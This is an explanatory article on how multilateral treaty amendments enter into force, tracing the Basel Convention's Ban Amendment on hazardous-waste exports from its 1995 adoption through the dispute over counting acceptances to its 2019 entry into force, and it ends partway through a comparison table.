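# Ratification delays of treaty amendments: the Basel Ban Amendment, 1995 to 2019, and limits on AI training

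## How does an amendment to a treaty become binding?

An amendment changes the text of a treaty that is already in force. In most treaties with many members, this takes two steps, which can be years apart. First, a meeting of the parties (the states, and bodies such as the European Union, that have consented to the treaty) agrees on the new wording. Then each government decides whether to accept it, and the amendment usually has no legal effect until a set share of them has done so. The parties to the Basel Convention agreed in September 1995 on the Ban Amendment, which forbids a group of mostly rich countries to export hazardous waste to the rest of the world, but it did not become law until December 2019, twenty-four years later. This delay is relevant to several proposals for an international limit on the computation that developers may use to train AI models, because such a limit would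 need to change as the technology did.

### From proposal to entry into force

Any party can usually propose an amendment. The treaty's secretariat, its permanent office, sends the text to the parties, who decide at a conference whether to adopt it. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any party to it.

A party becomes bound by an amendment by accepting it, and the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) describes the formalities. The government draws up an instrument of ratification, acceptance or approval. All three have the same legal effect, and this section calls them all "acceptance". The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs the instrument, which then goes to the depositary, the office that receives acceptances, counts them and announces the result. For more than 550 treaties, including the Basel Convention, the depositary is the UN Secretary-General,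 and an instrument has no effect until it reaches UN headquarters in New York. The amendment enters into force once enough instruments have arrived, often after a further waiting period.

Acceptance lags behind adoption because the delegates who vote at a conference can seldom change their own country's law. A government may need its parliament's approval before it takes on a new obligation, and it may need new legislation to carry the obligation out, such as customs rules and penalties to enforce a ban on exporting waste. A government that accepts an amendment before passing that legislation could be in breach from the day the obligation binds it. The state would be responsible for the breach, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the general rules on treaties, it could not use its domestic law as an excuse.

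There is generally no deadline for ratifying an amendment. A parliament's vote does not count towards the required total until the government deposits its instrument of ratification, a step that a busy ministry can leave undone for a long time. Ratification can therefore stall through inattention as well as opposition.

Governments that want to move sooner have one option, provisional application, in which they agree to follow a text before it enters into force. This commitment is weak because a state can end it by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, unless the governments have agreed otherwise.

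### The three choices in an amendment clause

Treaty drafters must decide in the amendment clause what share of the parties has to accept an amendment, which group that share is calculated from, and whom the amendment binds once that share is reached. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations guide for treaty drafters, collects clauses that differ widely on these points.

| Treaty | Share required | Base of the count | Whom the amendment binds |
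|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Two-thirds, including every permanent member of the Security Council | UN members, no date given | All members |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court (general rule) | Seven-eighths | Parties, no date given | All parties |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | Three-fourths | Parties, no date given | Parties that accept |
| Landmine ban convention | A majority | Parties, no date given | Parties that accept |
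| Agreement on the privileges of the International Criminal Court | Two-thirds | Parties at the date of adoption | Parties that accept |
| Nuclear test ban treaty (not in force) | All | Parties that voted for the amendment | All parties |
| Convention against organized crime | None | None | Each party, ninety days after its own deposit |

The required share of parties gets most of the attention and is the easiest of the three to understand. A high share protects governments from being rushed, but it also slows change. Parties that want to move faster can sometimes avoid it by giving an amendment its own entry clause. The 1999 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, had a clause that required twenty acceptances and set a target date of 1 January 2001.

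Most of the clauses in the table do not specify which parties the required share is calculated from. Suppose that a treaty has 80 parties when they adopt an amendment, that three-fourths must accept it, and that the membership later doubles to 160. The fixed-time approach takes the share from the parties at the date of adoption, so the number needed stays at 60. The current-time approach takes it from all the parties at the time of counting, so every four new members add three to the acceptances required, and the number rises to 120. New members can accept the amendment themselves, but those that join the treaty without doing so delay its entry into force.

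When a clause gives no date for counting the parties, the Secretary-General uses the current-time approach, which the United Nations guide also calls the "moving target" approach. The Secretary-General used it as early as 1973, for an amendment to the UN Charter. According to the guide, clauses without a date confuse states. It recommends that drafters specify either a fixed number of acceptances or the date from which to calculate the share. The Basel Convention specifies neither, and the parties argued for years over what its wording, "three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them", meant.

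Under most treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, because governments dislike having obligations imposed on them. One treaty can therefore come to contain two sets of rules, which is sometimes unworkable. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adopted an amendment to enlarge its expert committee from ten members to eighteen. Two-thirds of the parties had accepted it by November 2002, but under the convention it bound only those that had accepted it. On a strict reading, the committee would have had eighteen members for some states and ten for the others. The parties instead treated the amendment as binding on everyone. Treaties that set up international organizations, such as the UN Charter, avoid the problem by making amendments binding on all members when they take effect.

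### What happens between parties that accept and parties that do not

The Vienna Convention has a default rule for when some parties accept an amendment and others do not, which applies unless the treaty has its own. Article 40, in the official text printed by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980), gives every state that has consented to a treaty the right to take part in deciding on a proposed amendment, but no power to bind another state to it. Under paragraph 4, a party that does not accept the amendment stays under the old text. The paragraph also refers to Article 30(4)(b), which says that when two states have only one version of a treaty in common, that version governs their dealings with each other.

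Three states, A, B and C, are parties to a treaty that allows waste to cross a border if the receiving state has agreed in writing. An amendment replaces that rule with a flat ban on shipments between parties. A and B accept it, C does not, and the amendment enters into force.

- Between A and B the ban applies. A may not ship waste to B, even if B would be glad to have it.
- Between A and C the old text governs. If C ships waste to A with A's written consent, C has broken no promise.
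- Between B and C the old text governs as well, for the same reason.

A fourth state, D, that joins the treaty afterwards becomes a party to the new text unless it expresses a different intention (Article 40(5)). In its dealings with C, however, D is a party to the old text.

The rule covers only what two particular states owe each other. Suppose the amendment had instead required each accepting state to stop its exports to a whole class of countries. A would then owe that duty to B, and C's refusal to accept would not release A from it. The Ban Amendment works this way. An exporting country that accepts it has to stop shipments to the whole class, including countries that have not accepted it. An exporting country that does not accept it can continue under the old rules, so the amendment's effect depends a good deal on which exporters accept it, not only on how many parties do.

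### The Basel Convention and its two routes of change

The Basel Convention regulates the movement of hazardous waste across borders. It was adopted at a conference in Basel, Switzerland, on 22 March 1989 and entered into force on 5 May 1992. The United Nations' depositary record, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, lists 191 parties; the United States signed in 1990 but has never ratified. The original text restricts the trade without forbidding it. Under the provisions published on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, the exporting state must notify the importing state of a planned shipment in writing, or make the exporter do so. The exporting state may not allow the shipment until the importing state has consented in writing and confirmed that a contract provides for environmentally sound handling of the waste after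 it arrives. States through which the waste passes also have a say. Parties may not export to a party that has banned such imports, and they may not trade in waste with non-parties except under a separate agreement with comparable safeguards. Article 15 required the parties to evaluate the convention three years after its entry into force and, if necessary, consider a complete or partial ban.

The Conference of the Parties (COP), the Basel Convention's regular decision-making meeting, can change the convention in two ways. They differ mainly in whether a government that does not respond is bound by the change.

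Article 17 governs amendments to the text of the treaty itself. The secretariat must send a proposed amendment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will vote on it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the amendment by a three-fourths majority of the parties present and voting. Only yes and no votes count, so abstentions don't affect the result. Parties then send their acceptances to the depositary. Ninety days after the depositary has received enough of them, the amendment enters into force for the parties that sent them. For any party that accepts later, it enters into force ninety days after that party's own deposit. The amendment needs many more acceptances than the convention itself did. According to the Basel Convention's *Text of the Convention* page, the treaty entered into force after twenty ratifications.

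Article 18 covers changes to the annexes, the technical lists at the back of the convention. The COP adopts these changes in the same way, by consensus or a three-fourths vote, but parties don't have to accept them individually. The depositary notifies the parties, and each then has six months to declare that it cannot accept the change. As the secretariat explains on the Basel Convention's *Amendments* page, the change then binds every party that has not made this declaration. Under this procedure, which lawyers call opt-out, a government that does nothing is bound by the change, whereas it would not be bound by an Article 17 amendment.

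An objection under Article 18 exempts only the party that makes it, but under a 1958 agreement on vehicle parts, a single objection within three months blocks an amendment for every party. The Basel parties can also decide when the six-month wait before an annex amendment takes effect begins, because it runs from the depositary's notice, not the vote. When they rewrote Annex IV, which lists the operations that count as disposal, they asked the depositary to send its notice on 1 July 2029 so that the new list takes effect on 1 January 2030.

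The faster route, under Article 18, is open only to scientific, technical and administrative matters. It still allows substantial changes, because the annexes help to define which wastes the convention covers, and the parties have used it to extend the convention's controls on plastic and electronic waste. The Ban Amendment, a general prohibition on exports from one group of countries to another, had to go through Article 17 because it added a new article to the convention, along with a new annex naming the countries it restricts. It is still the only amendment the parties have adopted by that route, according to the Basel Convention's *Proposed amendments* page, although a Russian proposal to change Article 6 is under consideration.

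Its course, in four dates:

- 22 September 1995: the third COP adopts the amendment. The UK government's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (2024) reproduces the certified text.
- 2004: the UN Office of Legal Affairs, which carries out the depositary's work, advises that the three-fourths should come from all current parties.
- 2011: the tenth COP decides otherwise and takes the three-fourths from the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted.
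- 5 December 2019: the amendment enters into force for the parties that have accepted it.

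## What did the Ban Amendment prohibit, and who supported and opposed it?

In 1992 the parties to the Basel Convention asked rich countries to stop some exports of hazardous waste to poorer countries. In 1994 they decided that all such exports should stop, and in 1995 they adopted an amendment to write this into the treaty. By then few governments still defended exporting the waste for burial or burning, but governments continued to disagree about exporting it for recycling.

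### From a request to an amendment

Many developing countries had wanted a ban in the original treaty and got only its system of notice and consent. They tried again in December 1992, at the COP's first meeting (COP1) in Piriápolis, Uruguay. The Group of 77 (G-77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, asked for an end to all hazardous waste exports from members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich industrial economies. India's chief delegate said industrialised countries were always asking for sacrifices for the global good, such as an end to logging, and asked them in return to "keep your own waste". Puckett, who ran Greenpeace's toxic waste campaign at the time, recounts the exchange in *The Basel Ban* (1997).

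The Basel Convention's *Decision I/22* (1992) gave the G-77 much less than it wanted. In it, the parties asked industrialised countries to prohibit exports to developing countries for disposal, and asked developing countries to prohibit imports. Waste for recycling could still move under the ordinary rules while a technical group studied the matter. The European Community was content with that division. According to Hansard (1992), a British minister told Parliament that the Community's new regulation would prohibit most exports for disposal and only control those for recovery, though Denmark intended to press for a ban covering all developing countries.

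At COP2, in Geneva in March 1994, the European Union proposed to keep allowing waste exports for recycling to countries that volunteered for a published list. The G-77 and Denmark each proposed a total ban. *A Victory for Environment and Justice* (Puckett and Fogel, 1994), Greenpeace's account of the week, reports that the G-77's chair, Devanesan Nesiah of Sri Lanka, would negotiate only on the starting date and said the group was willing to call a vote. China and ten Central and Eastern European governments backed a total ban. The EU's common position then collapsed, and by the last day only Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States still opposed one.

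The parties adopted the Basel Convention's *Decision II/12* by consensus on 25 March. It immediately prohibited exports of hazardous waste from OECD to non-OECD states for final disposal, and prohibited exports for recycling or recovery after 31 December 1997. Until then, a non-OECD state that still wanted recyclable waste was to tell the secretariat which kinds it would take, how much, how the waste would be processed, and where the residues would end up. The drafters wrote "non-OECD" instead of "developing" to protect the former communist countries, where Western European traders had found new customers after 1989.

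Decision II/12 was a conference decision and not part of the treaty, although it was worded like a law. *Exportverbot für Giftmüll soll rechtskräftig werden* (Bernstorff, 1995), a report by one of Greenpeace's delegates, describes the dispute that followed over whether it was binding. Some governments held that the COP had authority over the convention and could issue binding interpretations of it, and Sweden put the decision into national law. Germany considered it only a resolution, because a new obligation required a formal proposal six months before the meeting. Ulrich Beyerlin, an international lawyer who wrote an opinion for Greenpeace, agreed with Germany and recommended an amendment. Rafe Pomerance, the head of the American delegation, also argued that the decision had political but not legal force, in a leaked memorandum described in Down To Earth's *A hazardous workshop*.

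An amendment would remove the doubt, but only for governments that accepted it, and proposing one meant arguing over the ban again. Puckett complained that supporters had to win the ban twice. The delay also gave opponents time to contest it. *Ban on toxic waste exports to poor countries to be challenged* (Chatterjee, 1995) reported that Australia, Canada, France, the United States and the International Chamber of Commerce had paid for a workshop on the ban, which Senegal hosted in Dakar in March 1995. Denmark and its Nordic neighbours still pressed for an amendment, and Norway formally proposed it.

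### What the text prohibits

The amendment that COP3 adopted on 22 September 1995 has three parts, set out in full in Decision III/1 of the Basel Convention. One is a new preamble paragraph recognising that shipments of hazardous waste, "especially to developing countries", carry a high risk of unsound management. The paragraph creates no duty, but it explains why the amendment treats a whole class of shipments as too risky instead of leaving governments to judge each one, as the original treaty did.

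The first paragraph of the new Article 4A requires each party listed in Annex VII to prohibit exports of hazardous waste for final disposal, such as landfill or incineration, to any state outside that annex. The second paragraph extends this ban to exports for operations that recover something from the waste, such as re-refining used oil, after a phase-out ending on 31 December 1997.

The recycling ban is slightly narrower than the disposal ban. It covers waste that is hazardous under the convention's own annexes, but not waste that is hazardous only under the national law of the exporting, importing or transit country. Costa Rica reserved its position on the amendment for that reason. Bernstorff thought the negotiators had overlooked the point in the rush.

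Annex VII lists members of the OECD, members of the European Community (now the EU) and Liechtenstein. A country that joins either organisation therefore joins the list, and loses the protection that the ban gave it as a destination for waste. Liechtenstein belonged to neither, but got onto the list at the last moment with Austria's help. Supporters of the ban disliked this precedent because a country that wanted to import waste could apply for the same treatment. According to Puckett, Monaco and Israel had applied by 1997.

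The amendment bars Austria from shipping spent car batteries to a lead smelter in the Philippines, even if the Philippines consents. Under the original convention, Austria could allow the shipment with that consent. The Philippine government might well give it, since Chatterjee noted in 1995 that the country's ban on hazardous imports did not cover recyclable waste, including these batteries. The amendment applies because Austria is in Annex VII and has accepted the amendment, the Philippines is outside the annex, the lead and acid make the batteries hazardous under the convention's lists, and smelting them is a recovery operation.

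Small changes to the shipment change the result:

| Shipment | Result under the amendment |
|---|---|
| Austrian batteries to a landfill in the Philippines | Prohibited by the first paragraph |
| Austrian batteries to a smelter in Canada | Possible with consent, because Canada is in Annex VII |
| Malaysian batteries to a smelter in the Philippines | Possible with consent, because Malaysia is not in Annex VII |
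| Austrian waste that is hazardous only under Philippine law, for recycling | Possible with consent, because the recycling ban does not cover it |
| Australian batteries to a smelter in the Philippines | Possible with consent, because Australia has not accepted the amendment |

Australia had not accepted the amendment by April 2026, according to *Country Status*, a table kept by the Basel Action Network, which campaigns for the ban. The amendment bound no country until December 2019, so the 1997 date never had force as treaty law. The EU applied the ban earlier under its own rules.

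Parties disagreed about whether the amendment left an exception under Article 11 of the convention, which allows them to make separate agreements on waste with other states. Australia told COP3 that the amendment had not removed that right. If Australia was right, an Annex VII country could keep exporting waste to any country willing to sign such an agreement. The European Commission's head of waste policy wrote in February 1996 that these agreements would circumvent Article 4A and were legally unacceptable. The parties had still not settled the question in 1999, when the law journal article *Australia's Opposition to the Basel Ban Amendment* appeared.

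### The case for the ban

Supporters' case for the ban began with the rising price of disposal. By Puckett's figures, burying a ton of hazardous waste in the United States cost $15 in 1980 and $250 in 1989, while indebted countries badly needed foreign currency. In 1988 Guinea-Bissau briefly agreed to take more than 15 million tonnes for $600 million, four times its gross national product. Supporters doubted that a system built on consent could protect a government in that position, since it may consent to almost anything. Nesiah told COP2 that the weaker proposals would send waste "from countries that can cope to countries that cannot".

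National import bans had not kept hazardous waste out. Raghavan (1995) reported in *Toxic Waste Trade Ban Firms Up* that more than a hundred countries had such bans by 1995, but traders packaged and labelled waste as something else, and the firms at both ends might have disappeared by the time officials caught up. Supporters therefore wanted to oblige exporting countries to stop the shipments. In its press release on the amendment, the secretariat similarly said that developing countries lacked the money, technical skills and institutions to monitor imports, and that an export ban would partly make up for this (Basel Convention, 1995).

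Supporters also hoped the amendment would push industry to produce less waste. Puckett cited Germany, where industrial use of toxic halogenated solvents fell from 180,000 tonnes in 1989 to 50,000 in 1992, after a ban on burning hazardous waste at sea. The timing fits his argument, but the figures alone can't show how much of the fall was due to the ban.

The ban included recycling because exporters increasingly claimed that their waste would be put to further use. In Greenpeace's records of waste deals, the share making such claims rose from 36% in 1980–88 to 89% in 1993. Puckett divided these schemes into "sham" recycling, in which the waste was dumped or burned on arrival, and "dirty" recycling, which recovered material but poisoned workers and neighbours. During COP3, Greenpeace showed delegates a video of barefoot, unprotected workers handling toxic zinc ash from Germany and the Netherlands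 at a plant near Bhopal that India's environment ministry had praised as a model.

Greenpeace's records mixed proposed deals with completed ones, and Puckett himself called such data anecdotal. The records are better evidence that traders were adopting the recycling label than of the overall harm from recycling. But they do show that a ban on exports for disposal alone would have missed most of the deals Greenpeace knew about.

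### The case against it

Canada told COP3 that the evidence justified a ban on exports for final disposal, and promised not to authorise any such exports to countries outside the OECD. It objected to the ban on exports for recycling, and the Basel Convention's *Decisions and Report Adopted by the Third Meeting of the Conference* (1995) records similar concerns from Australia and New Zealand. At COP2, Japan had also favoured leaving recycling exports alone.

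Critics thought that the line between countries was in the wrong place. Australia's delegate complained of a "simplistic differentiation between groups of countries". Membership of the OECD says little about whether a particular smelter is safe, and South Korea argued that the importing country had a sovereign right to decide. The 24-member group that negotiated the amendment spent its first days on an alternative with three lists, which Bernstorff describes:

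- OECD members, plus newly industrialised countries able to treat waste to a comparable standard
- countries with some capacity and an interest in the raw materials
- the least developed countries, and any others without the capacity or the interest

Countries on the first two lists could have kept trading with one another under permits, but their exports to countries on the third would have stopped. South Korea wanted each country to choose its own list. The G-77 rejected the whole scheme on the third day.

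Puckett replied to this objection that the OECD line marked off the countries that produced most of the world's hazardous waste and where disposal cost the most, so firms there had the strongest reason to export. He said the line had never been a measure of technical ability. A fair test of capacity, he argued, would also have to cover enforcement, labour protection and liability law, and nobody could make a country live up to its claims. Critics looked at the plant receiving the waste, while supporters looked at the incentives of the firm exporting it. The supporters' approach is much easier to enforce, but it shuts out some plants that could do the work safely.

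The United States also objected on trade grounds. It could lobby but not vote, because it had signed the convention but not ratified it. It told other governments that the ban might breach World Trade Organization rules, since it stopped exports from OECD to non-OECD countries but did not restrict trade among non-OECD countries. Chatterjee quoted internal American documents that described "categorical trade bans" as undesirable on both environmental and trade grounds. According to a leaked memorandum in *SA under pressure to resist world ban on toxic* (Koch, 1995), Australian officials made a similar argument in private, telling South Africa not to presume that Australia would waive its rights under GATT, the world trade agreement.

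The economic stakes were considerable. The Ocean Foundation's *Trade in Hazardous Waste* cites an OECD estimate that international trade in recoverable metals and metal-bearing waste was worth $16 billion in 1989, though this was not limited to hazardous waste or to exports to poorer countries. Indian officials told Raghavan that using imported scrap could do less environmental damage than mining, and that a blanket ban would force Indian industry to buy more expensive new metal from OECD countries. At COP3, industry representatives, including the Bureau of International Recycling, warned that recycling plants would close and their workers would not find other jobs. Greenpeace replied that the ban did not cover uncontaminated scrap metal, because the convention did not classify it as hazardous.

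Who was right depended on definitions the parties had not finished. In Decision III/1, they acknowledged that the lists of hazardous and non-hazardous wastes were incomplete and told the technical group to give this work priority. Brazil, Canada and Australia all wanted clearer definitions. In *Basel Convention on Transboundary Movement of Hazardous Wastes*, Sundram (1997), a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency writing in a personal capacity, accused the parties of "unseemly haste". He asked why they had not considered milder measures, such as a joint environmental impact statement from exporter and importer, or a UN inspection team.

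### Why opponents let the text through

The alliance behind the ban was weaker in 1995 than in 1994. Bernstorff wrote that after lobbying tours by Australia and the United States, delegates from India, the Philippines, South Korea, Brazil, Chile, Hungary, Estonia and Israel argued for imports in the working groups or the plenary. Industry sent 62 lobbyists, while environmental groups sent eight observers. Metal producers and scrap dealers organised the industry side, though quite a few of the lobbyists came from trades the convention did not affect, such as waste paper. The chemical industry no longer cared about exporting waste and sent a single observer. Disposal firms stayed neutral because they gained more from high prices at home than from occasional cheap exports. The EU, which Sweden, Finland and Austria had joined that year, now backed the ban, and this made up for the support lost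 among developing countries.

The meeting adopted the text in its last hour. Raghavan watched the president, Bakary Kante of Senegal, introduce the draft, promise to have it read aloud, and bring down the gavel before anyone had read it. Kante dismissed several protests. Then Japan asked how the secretariat could expect voluntary funds when it ran meetings like this. Kante apologised, called a short recess and let a few delegations state their reservations or opposition. He put the text to the meeting again, mentioning that the interpreters were about to leave, and nobody objected.

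This was enough for a consensus, which means only that no delegation formally objects. Several countries had misgivings but did not ask for a vote. Russia said that it could not accept the amendment and did not consider itself bound, because the wording was broader than the draft circulated earlier and the parties had too little time to study it. Sri Lanka and Costa Rica recorded reservations. Canada said that it could not consider ratifying until the technical group had clarified the definitions, and Australia said that it would do so only when that work was finished to its satisfaction.

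The opponents had little reason to force a vote. Adoption did not bind any country, so a government that disliked the amendment could let it pass and then decline to accept it. Forcing a vote would have meant opposing the G-77 and the EU in public, and perhaps losing. Joining the consensus also brought concessions. At COP2, by Puckett and Fogel's account, the opponents had little left to bargain with except an offer to join the consensus, and the final text gave them a later date for the recycling ban. At COP3, Australia welcomed the transfer of the country list to an annex, where other countries could be added, and South Korea obtained a reference to sovereign rights in the opening part of the decision.

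The technical group finished its lists in February 1997, but Canada still did not accept the amendment. In later testimony to the Canadian Parliament, available on openparliament.ca, an official said Canada had not ratified because the amendment prohibits exports for recycling, and gave car batteries as an example of a trade with environmental and economic benefits. Canada therefore objected to the ban on recycling exports itself, and better definitions could not have resolved that objection.

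## Three-fourths of which parties?

Governments that disliked the Ban Amendment could decline to accept it, but they could not stop it from becoming law among those that accepted it if enough did. The number required depended on one badly drafted clause in the convention. During the 2000s, proposed answers ranged from 62 acceptances to about 130.

### The disputed words

Under Article 17(5), which the Basel Convention's page on amendments quotes in full, an amendment enters into force "between Parties having accepted them" ninety days after the depositary has received instruments from "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". "Them" refers to amendments, in the plural. For amendments to a protocol, a separate agreement attached to the convention, the share is two-thirds, again followed by "who accepted them".

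The words "who accepted them", which follow "three-fourths of the Parties", seem to pick out a smaller group. This could be the parties that have ratified the amendment, the parties that adopted it at the meeting, or all the parties of 1995. The words could also add nothing, in which case the count would include all current parties. Without them, this would have been an ordinary undated clause like the Kyoto Protocol's, and governments could have argued only about the date of the count.

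Taken literally, the words mean the parties that have ratified. "Acceptance" appears earlier in the paragraph as an instrument that a government deposits, so the parties "who accepted" an amendment should be those that have deposited one. But this reading makes the clause circular. If A parties have accepted, the clause requires 0.75A acceptances, and A is always more than 0.75A, so the first acceptance would always be enough. Finland's came first, in September 1996, so the amendment would have entered into force that December with Finland as its only member. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 November* (2006), a record of the eighth COP (COP8) by a service that covers UN environmental meetings, mentions no delegation that defended this reading.

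The French text, one of the convention's six equally authentic versions, makes the problem worse. The English wording shifts from "Parties having accepted them" to "Parties who accepted them", which leaves a little room to argue that the drafters had two groups in mind. The French clause, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle sur le contrôle des mouvements transfrontières*, uses "Parties les ayant acceptés" both times.

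Some delegations at COP8 avoided the circle by taking "accepted" to mean "agreed to at the meeting", and argued for three-fourths of the parties that had adopted the amendment at COP3. This reading gives the words "who accepted them" a purpose, and lawyers usually try to read a treaty so that every word has one. But the same sentence refers to amendments "adopted in accordance with paragraphs 3 or 4", using "adopted" for the decision at the meeting, which suggests that the drafters meant something different by "accepted".

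It is also hard to say who adopted the amendment, because nobody voted on it. Russia rejected the text but did not block it, so it is unclear whether to count it as an adopter. Attendance is also hard to use as a count. Raghavan reported over a hundred countries at the meeting, but the convention had fewer than a hundred parties at the time, so his figure must include observers.

A vote would have produced a list of the parties in favor, but a threshold of three-fourths of that list could let a minority of the treaty's parties bring an amendment into force. Suppose a treaty has 160 parties, 100 of them attend a meeting, and 75 vote for an amendment while 25 vote against. Three-fourths of 75 rounds up to 57 acceptances, about a third of the membership, because the calculation excludes the parties that were absent or voted against.

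The fixed-time approach avoids these problems by counting every state that was a party on the day of adoption, whether or not it attended, which gives a list anyone can check. The wording supports this approach only loosely, since "who accepted them" has to mean something like "who were in a position to accept them at the time". Supporters have sometimes confused it with the count of adopters. Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment* describes the base as the parties "present and voting" in 1995, though the group's own list is a list of members and there was no vote.

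The current-time approach reads the words "who accepted them" as describing the three-fourths, not the parties from which the share is taken. On this reading, the amendment enters into force once three-fourths of the parties have accepted it. This is grammatically possible but clumsy, and it makes the words redundant, because a party that has deposited an instrument has obviously accepted the amendment. The wording also gives no reason to count the parties today instead of in 1995; that part of the approach comes from the depositary's practice.

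The convention's text doesn't settle which parties the three-fourths is counted from. Its most natural reading is absurd, and every workable reading has to replace or ignore the words "who accepted them".

### The depositary's advice in 2004

By early 2004 the secretariat knew from the letters it had received that the parties disagreed considerably. It asked the UN Office of Legal Affairs how many acceptances an amendment needed, and from which parties. The Basel Convention's website has extracts from the replies.

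The Office answered in a memorandum of 8 March 2004. It wrote that calculating a percentage requires knowing the total and when to take it, and that Article 17(5) did not specify when. The depositary was therefore "bound" to follow the Secretary-General's usual practice, the current-time approach, and could have used the fixed-time approach only if the treaty required it. The convention had 159 parties. Three-fourths of 159 is 119.25, so the amendment would enter into force ninety days after the 120th acceptance. The Office added that it would have to recalculate this figure each time another state joined.

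The secretariat then asked for a formal legal opinion. In a letter of 5 May 2004, the Office confirmed the memorandum. It explained that there was no precedent, because no other amendment to the convention had ever reached the depositary. Neither the clause nor the *travaux préparatoires*, the records of the original negotiations, seemed to help. The Office wrote that it therefore had to apply the Secretary-General's normal practice.

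The Office found no evidence of what the drafters had wanted, so it applied its default procedure, the current-time approach. The published extracts contain no explanation of the phrase "who accepted them". Relying on a default was reasonable, since a depositary for hundreds of treaties can't pick whichever count suits one side in each dispute. But it also meant that the parties could overrule the advice, and in 2007 the Office told the secretariat that it would follow any interpretation the parties formally agreed on.

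Until they did, the default made a large difference. In March 2004, 44 parties had accepted the amendment, little more than a third of the 120 required under the default. Under the fixed-time approach, it would have been halfway to the threshold, using the figure of 66 that later became standard.

### The arguments for each count

Governments divided over Article 17(5) much as they had over the ban itself. At COP8, in Nairobi in 2006, one proposal on the article came from the African, Arab and Latin American groups, the EU, Norway, Switzerland and four other states in Europe and the Caucasus. Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand made another. All four had questioned the ban on recycling exports in the 1990s, and none has accepted the amendment since. Some governments opposed the amendment's entry into force outright and used the count as a fallback argument, saying mainly that the amendment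 conflicted with World Trade Organization rules and that some definitions were ambiguous.

The meeting merged the two proposals into one decision, in which it acknowledged the disagreement and asked for written comments. The EU, Norway and the United States replied. In a second round, the EU and Norway commented again, along with Bahrain, Canada, China, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Japan.

In an angry speech to COP9, Basel Action Network (2008) argued for the fixed-time approach. The group asked why the drafters would have written "of the Parties who accepted them" if they had simply meant "of the Parties". This is a good argument against the current-time approach, but a weaker one for the fixed-time approach than the group supposed. If "who accepted them" must limit which parties are counted, it limits them to those that ratified the amendment or those that adopted it, whereas the fixed-time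 approach counts everyone who was a party in 1995.

The speech also appealed to what governments had expected. The group said the parties had for years spoken only of the fixed-time approach, and nobody had imagined any other until someone raised the ambiguity. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's 2006 background note partly supports this. It gives 62 as the accepted requirement and reports that the legal opinion had led some parties to think the real number was higher. Governments that had looked up the Secretary-General's practice would have known of another approach, but delegates who adopt a text in the last hour of a meeting do not usually check it.

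A better reason for the fixed-time approach is that the number of ratifications required does not grow as more countries join the treaty. A government that wants the amendment in force can see in 1995 how many others it has to persuade. Under the other approach, a convention becomes harder to amend as it gains members. Newcomers lose little by being left out of the count, because they join knowing that the amendment is pending, and it binds them only if they accept it.

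Parties that join after an amendment is adopted lose any influence over when it enters into force, which is the most serious objection to the fixed-time approach. Paraguay deposited its instrument for the convention six days after COP3 adopted the amendment. It accepted the amendment in August 1998, the tenth party to do so, but its acceptance did not count toward the three-fourths. By September 2019, more than half of the convention's parties had likewise joined too late for their acceptance to count. The 66 acceptances that finally brought the amendment into force came from 35% of the membership, far less agreement than "three-fourths" suggests.

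How much the choice of count matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If an amendment bound everyone, a share taken from an old membership list would let a minority impose rules on the rest. The Ban Amendment avoids this problem because it binds only the parties that accept it. A threshold can still reassure governments that they won't be the only ones to take on a burden, and an exporting country might want to know that its competitors would stop too. Neither count measures that, because both give Malawi's acceptance the same weight as Germany's, though only the Annex VII countries have exports to stop.

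Supporters of the current-time approach could also appeal to consistency. When Indonesia and Switzerland later proposed adopting the fixed-time approach, the United States warned against interpretations "motivated by a desire to reach a particular outcome". It feared unintended consequences, including for other treaties with similar wording. The concern about other treaties was fair, but the complaint about motives applied equally to governments that had opposed the ban and now favoured the approach that would keep it out of force.

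According to Down To Earth's *Nations discuss ban on toxic exports*, Japan told COP10 in 2011 that the movement of waste had changed over time and that recycling technology had improved. Japan was objecting to the amendment, not defending a way of counting, but if circumstances have changed that much, that is a reason to seek the consent of today's parties rather than those of 1995.

### How the target moves

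A little algebra shows how the current-time approach moves the target. Let N be the number of parties and A the number of acceptances. The shortfall is

0.75N − A

and the requirement is met once this falls to zero or below.

- If an existing party accepts, A rises by one and the shortfall falls by 1.
- If a state joins the convention without accepting the amendment, N rises by one and the shortfall grows by 0.75.
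- If a state joins and accepts at once, both rise by one and the shortfall falls by 0.25.

Four new members that accept immediately reduce the shortfall in acceptances only as much as one old member that accepts. If a proportion p of the newcomers accepts, each newcomer changes the shortfall by 0.75 − p on average, so growth in membership helps the amendment only when more than three-fourths of the newcomers accept it.

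The required number of acceptances is rounded up to a whole number, so it rises in steps as parties join. Chad became the 160th party two days after the Office of Legal Affairs wrote its memorandum, and the requirement stayed at 120. The Cook Islands joined in June 2004, raising the requirement to 121, and accepted the amendment the same day. Togo joined three days later, which raised the requirement to 122, and still has not accepted the amendment. The requirement rose to 123 when Liberia joined in September, and Liberia accepted the amendment a year later.

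Togo was more typical. The depositary's lists show that 98 parties have joined since COP3 adopted the amendment, and only about a third of them have accepted it. Of the 32 that joined after the memorandum, five have accepted. Because so few new parties accepted the amendment, the convention's growth moved it further from entry into force for years. On the day of adoption, 93 instruments for the convention had been deposited, so the amendment needed 70 acceptances and had none. In March 2004, eight and a half years later, it had 44 acceptances and needed another 76, six more than at adoption.

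Under the fixed-time approach, the shortfall is 66 minus the number of acceptances from those that were parties in 1995. The table below applies both approaches to the dates of deposit in the United Nations' list of parties to the convention and the United Nations Treaty Collection's list of acceptances. The current-time rows include the EU as a party, as the Office's figure of 159 did.

| | March 2004 | October 2011 | September 2019 | April 2026 |
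|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the convention | 159 | 178 | 187 | 191 |
| **Current-time approach** | | | | |
| Acceptances required | 120 | 134 | 141 | 144 |
| Acceptances received | 44 | 71 | 97 | 104 |
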